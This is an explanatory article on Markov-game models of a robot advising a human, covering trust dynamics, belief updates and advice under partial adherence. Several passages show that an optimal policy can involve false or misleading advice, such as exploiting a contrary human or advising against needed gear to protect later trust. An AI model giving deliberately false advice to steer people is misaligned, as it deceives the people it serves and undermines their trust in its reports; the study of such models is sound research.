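# Markov games between a robot and a human: models of advice and decision, and the optimal policies they produce

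## What a Markov game between a robot and a human is

A Markov game is a mathematical model of two or more agents who act step by step in a world whose next state depends on all their actions. Game theorists usually call it a stochastic game. One agent can be a robot, meaning any AI system that advises or assists, and another a human who makes decisions. The model can then be used to calculate how the robot should behave towards the human. The answer depends on how the human responds to the robot and on what each stands to gain, and small changes in either can reverse it.

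Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also called *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version was narrower than the modern one. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, it had two players with exactly opposed payoffs, finitely many states and moves, and some chance at every step that play would end. Shapley proved that each player in such a game has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. Later authors dropped the requirement that one player's gain be the other's loss, which most interactions between people and robots do not meet.

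### One decision-maker

With a single agent, a Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe its parts in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A state $s$ describes the agent's situation, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do there. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, scales a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent in effect looks about ten steps ahead, since $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

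"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems, because modellers can include in the state any part of the past they think matters.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a state onward:

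$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

An optimal policy makes this value as large as possible. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is optimal from all states at once and never needs to randomise. Its value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

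$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any available action gives.

An invented example with two states shows the equation at work. A cleaning robot's battery is either full or low. With a full battery the robot cleans, earns 2, and has an even chance of a low battery at the next step. With a low battery it can clean slowly, which earns 1 and leaves the battery low, or it can dock, which earns nothing but restores a full battery. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two Bellman equations are

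$$V(\text{full}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{full}) + 0.5\,V(\text{low})\,]$$

$$V(\text{low}) = \max\{\,1 + 0.9\,V(\text{low}),\;\; 0.9\,V(\text{full})\,\}$$

If docking is the better choice, then $V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{full})$, and solving gives values of 13.79 for a full battery and 12.41 for a low one. Docking is indeed better, because cleaning once more before docking would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 12.41 = 12.17$, slightly less than 12.41. A less patient robot, with $\gamma$ below $2/3$, should never dock, even with the same battery and floor.

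For larger problems, a computer finds the values by value iteration. It starts from a guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats the step with the result. Starting from zero, the robot's values are 2 and 1 after one pass and 3.35 and 1.90 after two. In both passes, slow cleaning has the higher value in the low state. On the third pass, docking has the higher value, 3.02 against 2.71, because the calculation now includes more of the later rewards from a full battery. Chen and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the method always converges.

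### Adding the human

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, write the game between a human and a robot as

$$M = \langle S,\; A^h,\; A^r,\; T,\; R^h,\; R^r \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A^h$ and $A^r$ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and the transition kernel $T(s' \mid s, a^h, a^r)$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. $R^h$ and $R^r$ are the human's and the robot's rewards. The game differs from an MDP in having two actions and two rewards instead of one of each.

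Models differ in how long the game runs, how rewards are scored, and what the state includes. Guo and colleagues let the game run for a fixed number of rounds and discount the rewards. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kind of tuple for one AI agent and one human but scores the learning agents by their average reward per step over the long run. In one variant, the state consists of the last two pairs of actions, so each side can react to the other's recent behaviour. Guo and colleagues include the human's trust in the robot in the state of a simulated search mission.

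Let $\pi$ be the robot's policy and $f$ the human's. There are now two value functions:

$$V^{r}_{\pi,f}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^r + \gamma\, V^{r}_{\pi,f}(s')\big], \qquad V^{h}_{\pi,f}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^h + \gamma\, V^{h}_{\pi,f}(s')\big]$$

Both expectations are over the same distribution of trajectories and differ only in which agent's reward they include. They have the subscripts $\pi$ and $f$ because each agent's actions directly affect the other's reward and also help determine the next state.

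The cleaning robot example shows both effects if docking works only when a person comes to plug the robot in. Suppose the person gets the same reward as the robot for clean floors, but loses 1 for each walk to the dock. If the robot always docks on a low battery and the person always comes, the low state is worth 12.41 to the robot and 8.62 to the person. If the person comes only half the time, the robot's value in the low state drops to 9, though its policy is the same. The robot would then do better to stop docking and clean slowly forever, which is worth 10. The two policies are equally good for the robot when the person comes about 61 per cent of the time.

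An agent's score with one partner therefore depends on both the agent and the partner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a two-state game with opposed rewards where one agent's fixed policy earns it 6.71 against a particular opponent. The most that agent could guarantee itself against a competent opponent is 4.74, so the surplus came from the opponent's mistakes. Similarly, a robot may perform well with one test user because of that user's habits.

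### Who moves first

In some models, such as the one in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), the human and the robot both observe the state and then act simultaneously. Guo and colleagues have the robot act first. The human sees the robot's action $a^r$ before deciding, so the human's policy takes the form $f(s, a^r)$. This human response function gives the human's action, or the probability of each action, for every combination of state and robot action. Guo and colleagues chose this order because it matches a supervisor who can step in. Any model of advice also needs this order, since nobody can follow or reject a recommendation they have not seen.

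Simultaneous play is the special case of robot-first play in which the human's response doesn't depend on the action the robot has just taken, so $f(s, a^r) = f'(s)$ for some function $f'$ of the state alone. A human who acts ten seconds after the robot is still playing a simultaneous game if they choose without looking at what the robot did.

A game in which the robot moves first can also be written as one where only one agent acts at a time. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) does this for a single-round game by turning the first mover's action into the state that the second mover faces, which adds one state for every action the first mover has.

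The order in which the robot and the person choose can change the outcome. When they choose simultaneously, the cleaning game can settle into a pattern where the robot never docks and the person never comes to plug it in. Neither can do better by changing alone. If the person sees the robot waiting at the dock before deciding, plugging it in is worth 9.64 to the person, while walking past is worth 9, even if both return to their old habits afterwards. A robot that can count on this response therefore has a reason to dock.

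### Shared, opposed and different rewards

Rewards are shared when $R^h = R^r$, as with a route planner and a driver whose common goal is the shortest trip. The players may share a reward even if only the human knows what it is. Rewards are opposed, or zero-sum, when $R^r = -R^h$, as with a chess program and its human opponent. In the remaining games, called general-sum, the rewards differ but are not exact opposites. In Losey and Sadigh's example, a human and a robot are setting a table. Both are rewarded for getting plates onto it, but each receives a higher reward if the other carries them.

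In their numerical example, each agent can carry up to two plates per step and loses points in proportion to the square of the number it carries in that step. At the end, each gains one point for every plate on the table. The game lasts two steps, and the penalty weight is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the human. If the robot carries all four plates, it scores 2.4 and the human scores 4. If the human carries them, the robot scores 4 and the human scores 2. Both want the plates on the table, but each prefers that the other carry them, a conflict that is common in assistance.

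How much of the single-agent theory carries over also depends on the type of reward. When the rewards are opposed, Garrido-Merchán explains, a version of value iteration still converges to a unique value, because Shapley's method replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with the solution of a small two-player game at each state. The players may have to randomise, since a predictable player loses a guessing game. When the rewards differ but are not opposed, no such general procedure exists. Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that a stable pair of policies exists, but there may be several such pairs with very different payoffs.

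### Four meanings of "optimal"

In an MDP, "the optimal policy" has a clear meaning because there is only one expected return to maximize. With two agents, each has its own expected return, which depends on both agents' policies. The literature uses at least four definitions of optimality, which differ mostly in their assumptions about the human.

A *best response* is the policy that gives the robot the highest value while the human's policy stays fixed. To find it, one averages the transition probabilities and rewards over the human's actions, then solves the resulting MDP. This assumes that the human follows a stable rule and that the robot has the right model of it, but the human need not be rational or even have a goal. Guo and colleagues assume a stationary human policy so that they can treat the whole game as an MDP. A fixed rule can still react to the robot's advice, or to a level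 of trust recorded in the state. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the method fails when the human revises the rule while the robot is learning, because the robot's MDP then changes too.

The *best joint policy* is the pair of policies that together earn the most reward. If the robot and the human have different rewards, someone has to decide how to weigh them, for instance by adding them. Using the best joint policy assumes that the human will carry out their half of the plan, which is a strong assumption even between partners with identical interests. Garrido-Merchán gives a game with a shared reward where two agents can coordinate on an outcome worth 10, 6 or 4, but lose 20 if one aims for the 10 and the other for the 6. While its partner is still choosing at random, an agent loses 3.33 on average by aiming for the 10 and gains 1.33 by aiming for the 4. Two agents that learn this way end up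 with the 4, though a single controller choosing both actions would have reached the 10 at once.

In a *Nash equilibrium* each agent's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing policy alone. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) points out that in a Markov game this condition applies to whole policies, not single actions. The human must therefore pursue a definite reward without error and correctly anticipate the robot's policy, which in practice usually means knowing the robot's reward. Losey and Sadigh describe a robot that plays its Nash policy as one that acts as if the human already knew its objective. Both agents must also settle on the same equilibrium when there are several. The simultaneous cleaning game has at least two. Docking with a reliable helper is worth 12.41 to the robot and 8.62 to the person from the low state, while mutual neglect is worth 10 to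 each, so the robot prefers the first equilibrium and the person prefers the second.

A *commitment solution*, or Stackelberg solution, is the best policy for a robot that fixes its policy first, knowing that the human will then choose a best response to it. This assumes that the human can find out the robot's policy, believes it will not change, and adapts to it fully. For two-player games in which the leader (here, the robot) may commit to randomising, Garrido-Merchán cites a proof that commitment never gives the leader less reward than a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game would, and that it gives no extra reward when the players' rewards are opposed. Any advantage from commitment depends on the human observing the robot's policy.

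The technical literature uses the name Stackelberg both for games where the leader only moves first and for games where it commits to a policy. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), the leader picks an action in the current state and the follower sees it before replying. In *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024), the leader fixes a policy for every state, and the follower then solves an ordinary MDP against it. A robot that only moves first shows the human one recommendation at a time and remains free to choose the next. A robot that commits to a policy has also settled what it will recommend in future situations, so the human can plan around those recommendations.

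## Putting the human's trust into the state

A robot that only gives advice affects the world through the person it advises. Its best recommendation therefore depends on how that person will respond, which depends partly on how good the robot's earlier advice turned out to be. The lasting effect of earlier advice on the person is usually called trust. Researchers in this field mostly treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Because an attitude is distinct from behaviour, a model of advice needs one rule for how trust changes with experience and another for what the human does at each level of trust.

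### From a game to a single-agent problem

In the 2023 model by Guo and colleagues, the human sees the robot's recommendation before acting. The robot can treat the game as an MDP as long as the human response function $f$ stays fixed.

Write $f(a^h \mid s,a^r)$ for the probability of each human action. The transition probabilities and rewards of that MDP are then averages over everything the human might do:

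$$P_f(s' \mid s,a^r) = \sum_{a^h} f(a^h \mid s,a^r)\, T(s' \mid s,a^h,a^r)$$

$$r_f(s,a^r) = \sum_{a^h} f(a^h \mid s,a^r) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^h,a^r)\, R^r(s,a^h,a^r,s')$$

The robot's recommendations are now the only actions left. The human has become part of the robot's environment, like a wheel that sometimes slips.

This works only if $f$ is a fixed function of the state. Suppose the state records only which site a search team has reached. Two teams arrive at site 8 and their robots give the same advice, but one robot has been right seven times in a row and the other has been wrong seven times. The first human will probably comply and the second probably won't, so no single function of site and advice describes them both. The chance of the next event depends on history as well as the current state, so the process is not Markov.

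The remedy is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. With a joint state $(s,\tau)$, where $\tau$ describes the human's trust, the response function $f(a^h \mid s,\tau,a^r)$ can again be fixed, even though the person's behaviour changes from site to site. If someone follows advice at a constant rate, the model doesn't need $\tau$. Each recommendation then affects both what the human does now and how much the human will trust the robot later.

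### The Beta model of trust

The rule for $\tau$ in most of this work comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent trust as a random number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which stand for the person's accumulated good and bad experience of the robot. Its mean is the predicted level of trust:

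$$\hat t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each success by the robot adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$. The table shows two hypothetical people over the same three rounds, with $w^s = 10$ and $w^f = 20$. They start with equal trust, but one person's trust is based on ten times as much experience.

| | Little experience: $(\alpha,\beta)$ and trust | Much experience: $(\alpha,\beta)$ and trust |
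|---|---|---|
| Start | (20, 10), 0.67 | (200, 100), 0.67 |
| After a success | (30, 10), 0.75 | (210, 100), 0.68 |
| After a failure | (30, 30), 0.50 | (210, 120), 0.64 |
| After a success | (40, 30), 0.57 | (220, 120), 0.65 |

For the newcomer, one failure outweighs two successes. The experienced user barely reacts to any of the three events. The state has to contain both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the mean alone does not determine how far the next event will move it.

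Guo and Yang chose this form to match three experimental findings: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it stabilizes with experience. The model reproduces the second finding only in some states. At $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 50$, a success raises trust from 0.17 to 0.29, while a failure lowers it only to 0.13. The model also ignores the order of events, so an early failure affects current trust as much as a recent one.

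If the robot is right with a constant probability $\rho$, trust approaches

$$\frac{\rho\, w^s}{\rho\, w^s + (1-\rho)\, w^f}$$

With the weights above, a robot that is right 80 per cent of the time ends up with trust of 0.67, and one that is right two-thirds of the time ends up with 0.5. Long-run trust equals the robot's reliability only if successes and failures have equal weight.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust in the drones after each trial. They fitted the model to each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models, which they had simplified to use only the robot's performance. When they used a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085, so some of the accuracy came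 from continuing to ask people to rate their trust.

### The search mission

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, put this trust model into a simulated mission. A human and a robot search 15 sites in a town. Before they start, a briefing gives a rough estimate of the danger at each site. The robot enters each site first, scans it for a more accurate estimate, and recommends whether the human should put on heavy protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, but a threat injures anyone who goes in without it. The costs at each site are:

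| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | health 1, time 300 | health 100, time 50 |
| No threat | health 0, time 250 | health 0, time 30 |

The right choice depends on how much health matters compared with time. With illustrative weights of 10 on health and 1 on time, and a probability $p$ of a threat, the expected loss is $250 + 60p$ with gear and $30 + 1020p$ without it. The two are equal at $p = 220/960$, or about 0.23, and above that the gear is worth wearing. The simulation uses weights of 1 and 0.2, which halve the importance of health relative to time and raise the threshold to 0.47.

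After each search the team knows whether there was a threat. The robot's advice counts as a success if it recommended gear when there was a threat or no gear when there was none. Trust therefore changes based on whether the advice was right, even when the human didn't follow it.

### What a distrustful human does

Both of the response models in the 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues have the human follow the robot with probability $\hat t$. They differ in what happens the rest of the time. Under the *disuse* model, the human ignores the robot and relies on the briefing, wearing gear with a probability equal to the briefing's estimate of the danger. Under the *reverse-psychology* model, the human does the opposite of what the robot recommends. If the briefing puts the danger at 0.3, the human wears gear with these probabilities:

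| | Trust 0.8 | Trust 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse, robot advises gear | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Disuse, robot advises no gear | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Reverse psychology, robot advises gear | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reverse psychology, robot advises no gear | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Switching the advice from "no gear" to "gear" changes the probability that the human chooses gear by $\hat t$ under disuse and by $2\hat t - 1$ under reverse psychology. A distrusted robot therefore has little influence over a human who ignores its advice, but it can strongly push a contrary human toward the opposite of what it recommends, which can make false advice the best policy. Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but the 2021 results come from simulations, so they don't show how often people respond to robots this way.

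The disuse model is crude in its own way, since a person relying on the briefing chooses at random and ignores the costs. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, refined it for a similar mission. When their simulated human does not simply defer to the robot, the probability of choosing an action $a$ is

$$p_a = \frac{e^{\kappa\, \mathbb{E}[R^h(a)]}}{e^{\kappa\, \mathbb{E}[R^h(a)]} + e^{\kappa\, \mathbb{E}[R^h(a')]}}$$

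where $a'$ is the other action. The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option by their own standards, from a coin toss at zero to near certainty at high values. The total probability of accepting advice $a$ is then $\hat t + (1-\hat t)\,p_a$. A robot using this model needs to know what the human values as well as how much the human trusts it.

### Solving the mission backwards

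The Bellman equation for the mission runs over sites and trust together. Let $q_n(a^r)$ be the probability that the advice proves right at site $n$: the estimated threat probability if the robot advises gear, and one minus that if it advises none. Let $r_n$ be the expected reward at the site, averaged over the threat and the human's response. Then

$$V_n(\alpha,\beta) = \max_{a^r}\Big\{ r_n(a^r,\alpha,\beta) + \gamma\big[\, q_n(a^r)\, V_{n+1}(\alpha+w^s,\beta) + (1-q_n(a^r))\, V_{n+1}(\alpha,\beta+w^f)\,\big]\Big\}$$

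with $V_{N+1} = 0$ after the last site. Because the mission has a definite end, a computer can solve this by backward induction. It finds the best advice at the last site for every level of trust, uses those values to find the best advice at the site before, and continues back to the start.

In a two-site example, a human with $(\alpha,\beta) = (20,10)$ follows the disuse model. The briefing gives a danger of 0.3 for both sites. The robot has already scanned both and estimates the danger at 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The weights are again 10 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

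At the second site, the expected cost is 286 with gear and 642 without it. The robot should advise gear at every level of trust, which gives an expected cost of $535 - 249\,\hat t$. Higher trust therefore lowers the expected cost, even though trust is not part of the reward. Successful advice at the first site would raise trust to 0.75 and give an expected cost of 348 at the second. Failed advice would lower trust to 0.40 and give an expected cost of 436.

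At the first site, gear is worth wearing, since 0.3 is above the threshold. Advising it gives an immediate expected cost of 284, against 329 for advising none. But there is a 70 per cent chance that the site is empty and the advice looks like a mistake. Including the discounted cost of the second site, the totals are 652 for advising gear and 666 for advising none. Honest advice is still better, but by 14 instead of 45. If there were one more site as dangerous as the last, the robot would do best to advise against gear even though it is worth wearing.

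The full mission is not much harder to solve. Since only the numbers of successes and failures matter, the human has only $n$ possible trust states on reaching site $n$, or 120 across all 15 sites. If the order mattered too, there would be 16,384 states at the last site alone. In the 2021 simulation, the robot has a scan only of the site it has reached, so it uses the briefing's estimates for the later sites and solves the remaining problem again at each new site.

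### Is trust one number, and is the response fixed?

People's reliance on a machine depends on more than trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, put 20 people in a driving simulator with a self-driving mode they could switch on and off. At some of the stops, participants rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. One participant tended to use the automation only when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. For other participants, a different subset of the three states predicted reliance. A robot that tracked only trust would misjudge a driver who trusts the car but takes over at roadworks.

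As before, one remedy is to add perceived risk and workload to the state. But each needs its own rule for how it changes and data to fit that rule, and the number of states grows quickly. With ten levels of each, the search mission's 120 trust states would become 12,000.

Success is also harder to define than the Beta model suggests. In the 2024 simulation by Bhat and colleagues, advice succeeds if following it would have given the human the better reward by the human's own weights. For someone who cares more about time than health, advice to use protection fails even when there is a threat. Mismatched weights destroyed trust mainly when threats were common. Trust could be low even when the human and the robot were equally cautious, because the robot chose by expected reward and the human judged it by what happened. At the first site in the example above, seven out of ten such recommendations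 look wrong afterwards, even though every one of them had the higher expected reward.

A fixed $f$ is a strong assumption too, both across people and over time. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone, which recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Participants rated their trust after every house. Many behaved roughly as the Beta model predicts. "Disbelievers" kept their trust low, and the trust of "oscillators" changed so rapidly that the model tracked it poorly. Refitting the parameters for each person solves the problem for the disbelievers but helps less with the oscillators, whose trust seems to depend on something outside the model.

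People may also learn what a robot is like and take advantage of it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) reports a study in which 30 people drove a simulated car past a robot car that was trying to merge into their lane, 20 times in a row with each of three controllers. When the robot was predictable and yielding, participants increasingly refused to let it in. A response function fitted to the first few encounters would have been wrong by the last. BAIT therefore adds two hidden variables to the state: the driver's slowly changing belief about how defensive the robot is, and a fast-changing balance between speed and safety. The driver's behaviour changes according to a fixed rule, so the robot still faces a single-agent problem.

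### Planning when trust is hidden

In the search mission the robot can calculate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly, because it sees every success and failure and already has the person's starting values and weights. Real robots have none of these numbers at first. They have to infer trust from what people do, which turns the MDP into a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The state still includes both the task and the human's trust, but the robot sees only part of it.

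The 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues also calls its model a POMDP, with $(\alpha,\beta)$ as the robot's belief about trust. But this belief changes only with the robot's successes and failures, so the robot learns nothing from the human rejecting its advice five times in a row. A robot that is uncertain about trust should treat each acceptance or rejection as evidence about it.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, set out the general method. The robot keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every possible joint state $x$. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

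$$b'(x') = \eta\, Z(o \mid x',a) \sum_{x} T(x' \mid x,a)\, b(x)$$

The sum predicts the new state, the factor $Z$ weights each possible state by how well it explains the observation, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The robot's policy then assigns an action to each belief rather than to each state.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probabilities needed for such an update. In its online experiment, people decided in each of 60 trials whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it by remote control. The model has two levels of trust, high and low. For a simple delivery, people with high trust always let the robot go alone, and people with low trust did so 51 per cent of the time.

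Suppose the robot starts out thinking that high and low trust are equally likely. The human sends it off alone, which raises the probability of high trust to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.51)$, or 66 per cent. The delivery then fails, and the robot can give a short or a long explanation. After a short one, high trust stays high with probability 0.83 and low trust always stays low. After a long one, high trust stays high with probability 0.74 and low trust becomes high with probability 0.10. The short explanation therefore leaves a 55 per cent chance of high trust, and the long one 52 per cent. If the robot had initially put the probability of high trust at only 20 per cent, the long explanation would have been better, leaving a 31 per cent chance of high trust compared with 27 per cent for the short one. The short explanation is better only when the probability of high trust after the human's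 choice is above about 53 per cent, so the robot needs a good estimate of trust even to choose between two explanations.

These probabilities come from the pooled data of 16 people. Taken literally, they imply that one refusal of a simple delivery proves that trust is low, which is far too strong a conclusion from so small a sample. Still, the model's median probability of high trust rose with participants' own trust ratings.

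Planning over beliefs also gives the robot a reason to choose actions that help it learn how much the human trusts it. In the search mission under the disuse model, suppose trust is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and the human puts on gear after the robot advises it. If the briefing had put the probability of danger at 0.9, the human would probably have worn gear anyway, so the probability of high trust rises only to 52 per cent. If the briefing had put it at 0.1, the probability of high trust rises to 75 per cent. Advice that contradicts what the human already believes is a better test of trust, and an optimal policy over beliefs accounts for the value of that information.

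Uncertainty about the human makes the problem larger, but *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) shows that an adviser loses nothing by keeping separate beliefs about the task and the human's internal state. For this to hold, the adviser must see everything the human sees about the task and every action the human takes. The paper updates the belief about the human using the advice and the next observation but not the human's action, which is the evidence the delivery example depends on. The update can include the action and still keep the two beliefs separate.

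Dave and colleagues also limit the damage that a wrong human model can do. If its predicted probabilities for the human's actions are never off by more than $\varepsilon$ in total variation (for two actions, the difference in the probability of either one), the adviser's loss is at most

$$4\varepsilon\Big(r^{\max} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\big(\lVert \hat V\rVert_\infty + r^{\max}\big)\Big)$$

where $r^{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\lVert \hat V\rVert_\infty$ is an upper bound on the value function. The guarantee is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, 15 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of one percentage point permits a loss of about 2.5 out of a possible 7.9. In practice a rough model can still be much better than none. In their simulated example, an operator skips minor repairs to a machine and loses motivation after major ones. Over ten steps, an adviser that ignored the operator's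 habits earned 2.8, and one with a learned model of them earned 8.2. Perfect obedience would have earned 14.0.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

Much of the recent work is about how to obtain a belief about the human's trust. Asking people interrupts the task. Tsoi and colleagues suggest using gaze, posture and distance from the robot instead. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) reports that machine-learning models can predict trust-related preferences from behaviour alone, but that the most informative signals differ from person to person.

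In the driving experiment, Jeevanandam and Jain combined occasional ratings with a second-by-second record of whether the automation was on. Their method keeps a set of all the mental states compatible with the data so far, without assigning them probabilities. It predicted reliance up to 60 seconds ahead better than a particle filter, a standard method that tracks many weighted guesses at once. For 11 participants, the set was consistent with at least 75 per cent of their later ratings. For two others it was consistent with only half, because their later behaviour no longer fitted the model learned from the earlier part of the drive. The program then refitted the model, which for one of the two produced wider and less informative sets. A robot planning with such an estimate would have to recompute its policy during the task.

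Mun and colleagues use a particle filter to update their estimates of the two hidden variables while the car is moving. To plan in real time, at about 0.11 seconds per step, the robot then replaces the whole belief with its average, so it can no longer choose actions for what they would reveal. The filter's accuracy with real drivers is hard to judge because nobody can observe a driver's true belief about the robot. The researchers reconstructed that belief afterwards from the recorded driving, using many of the same assumptions as the filter, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either matches what the driver believed.

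## Optimal advice for a human who follows only some of it

People often reject good advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent. Most such tools compute their recommendations as if people would follow all of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask how a robot's recommendations should account for people following only some of them.

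Their model leaves trust out of the state and describes the human by two things. The adherence $\theta$ is the probability that the human follows a recommendation. The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what the human does otherwise, such as a doctor's usual practice. If the robot recommends according to $\pi_{\text{rec}}$, the human in effect follows a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(a \mid s) = \theta\, \pi_{\text{rec}}(a \mid s) + (1-\theta)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)$$

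The disuse model from the search mission has the same form, with trust as $\theta$ and the briefing as the baseline, but in the present model $\theta$ stays constant.

The robot looks for the recommendations that make the mixture perform best:

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{rec}}}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Because the human's response is fixed, this is again an MDP. It follows that the robot has an optimal policy that gives one definite recommendation in each state and never changes over time, even though the human's behaviour remains partly random. Its Bellman equation is

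$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{\theta\, Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{base}}(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a')\Big\}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The second term in the braces is the same whatever the robot recommends, so the robot should recommend the action with the highest $Q$. Adherence affects that choice only through $V(s')$, the value of the next state given that the human will keep ignoring some of the advice.

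### When the best plan is bad advice

An invented addition to the search mission shows the effect. The team can reach the next part of town by the street, which is worth 4, or through a tunnel. The tunnel is worth 10 if the human puts on protective gear inside it and −10 if not. Without advice, the human takes the street, and would not put on the gear if they were in the tunnel.

For a human who follows all advice, the best plan is the tunnel with gear. But a human who follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$ puts on the gear only with that probability, so the expected value of being in the tunnel is $10\theta - 10(1-\theta) = 20\theta - 10$. This exceeds the street's value of 4 only when $\theta$ is above 0.7. Below that, the robot should recommend the street, even though the tunnel is better for a fully compliant human.

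If the robot always recommends the tunnel, the team can earn less than the 4 it earns without a robot. The human enters the tunnel with probability $\theta$ and otherwise takes the street, so the expected total is $20\theta^2 - 14\theta + 4$. The table compares this with the case of a human who decides once per mission whether to follow the robot throughout.

| Adherence $\theta$ | Tunnel advice, human decides at each step | Tunnel advice, human decides once |
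|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.35 | 1.55 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 9.4 |

With the first kind of human, a little adherence does harm, because the human may enter the tunnel without putting on the gear. With the second kind, recommending the tunnel is right at every level of adherence. A robot therefore needs to know how often the human refuses and whether the refusals are independent or come together. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their model is exact when refusals at different times are independent, but leave open what happens when they are not.

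They also prove that the damage from ignoring adherence has no upper limit. For any $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any size of loss, there is a problem in which advising the best plan for a compliant human does worse than the baseline by that much. If the robot adjusts its advice to $\theta$, the result is never worse than the baseline and never falls as adherence rises. The best advice changes only at certain values of $\theta$, such as 0.7 in the tunnel example, and close to full adherence it is the best plan for a compliant human.

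The threshold depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. In a simulated treatment problem from the same paper, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug, and the best plan is a low dose for mild illness and a high dose for severe illness. If the doctor's habit is always to give a low dose, this plan is the best advice only when $\theta$ is at least 0.82, and giving it at lower adherence loses up to 6.5 per cent of the achievable return. If the habit is always to give a high dose, the plan remains the best advice down to a $\theta$ of 0.20, and the loss is close to zero. In a machine-maintenance problem where the operator's habit is never to repair anything, the loss reaches 13.3 per cent.

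In some problems, the robot doesn't need to adjust its advice for partial adherence. In the original search mission, what the human wears at one site doesn't change the danger at the next. If adherence is constant, the robot should advise gear whenever the danger is above the threshold, whether the human follows 10 per cent of its advice or 90. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the same advice is optimal at every constant level of adherence whenever the human's actions have no effect on the next state. In the earlier two-site example, the robot's only reason to consider advising against gear was the effect on later trust.

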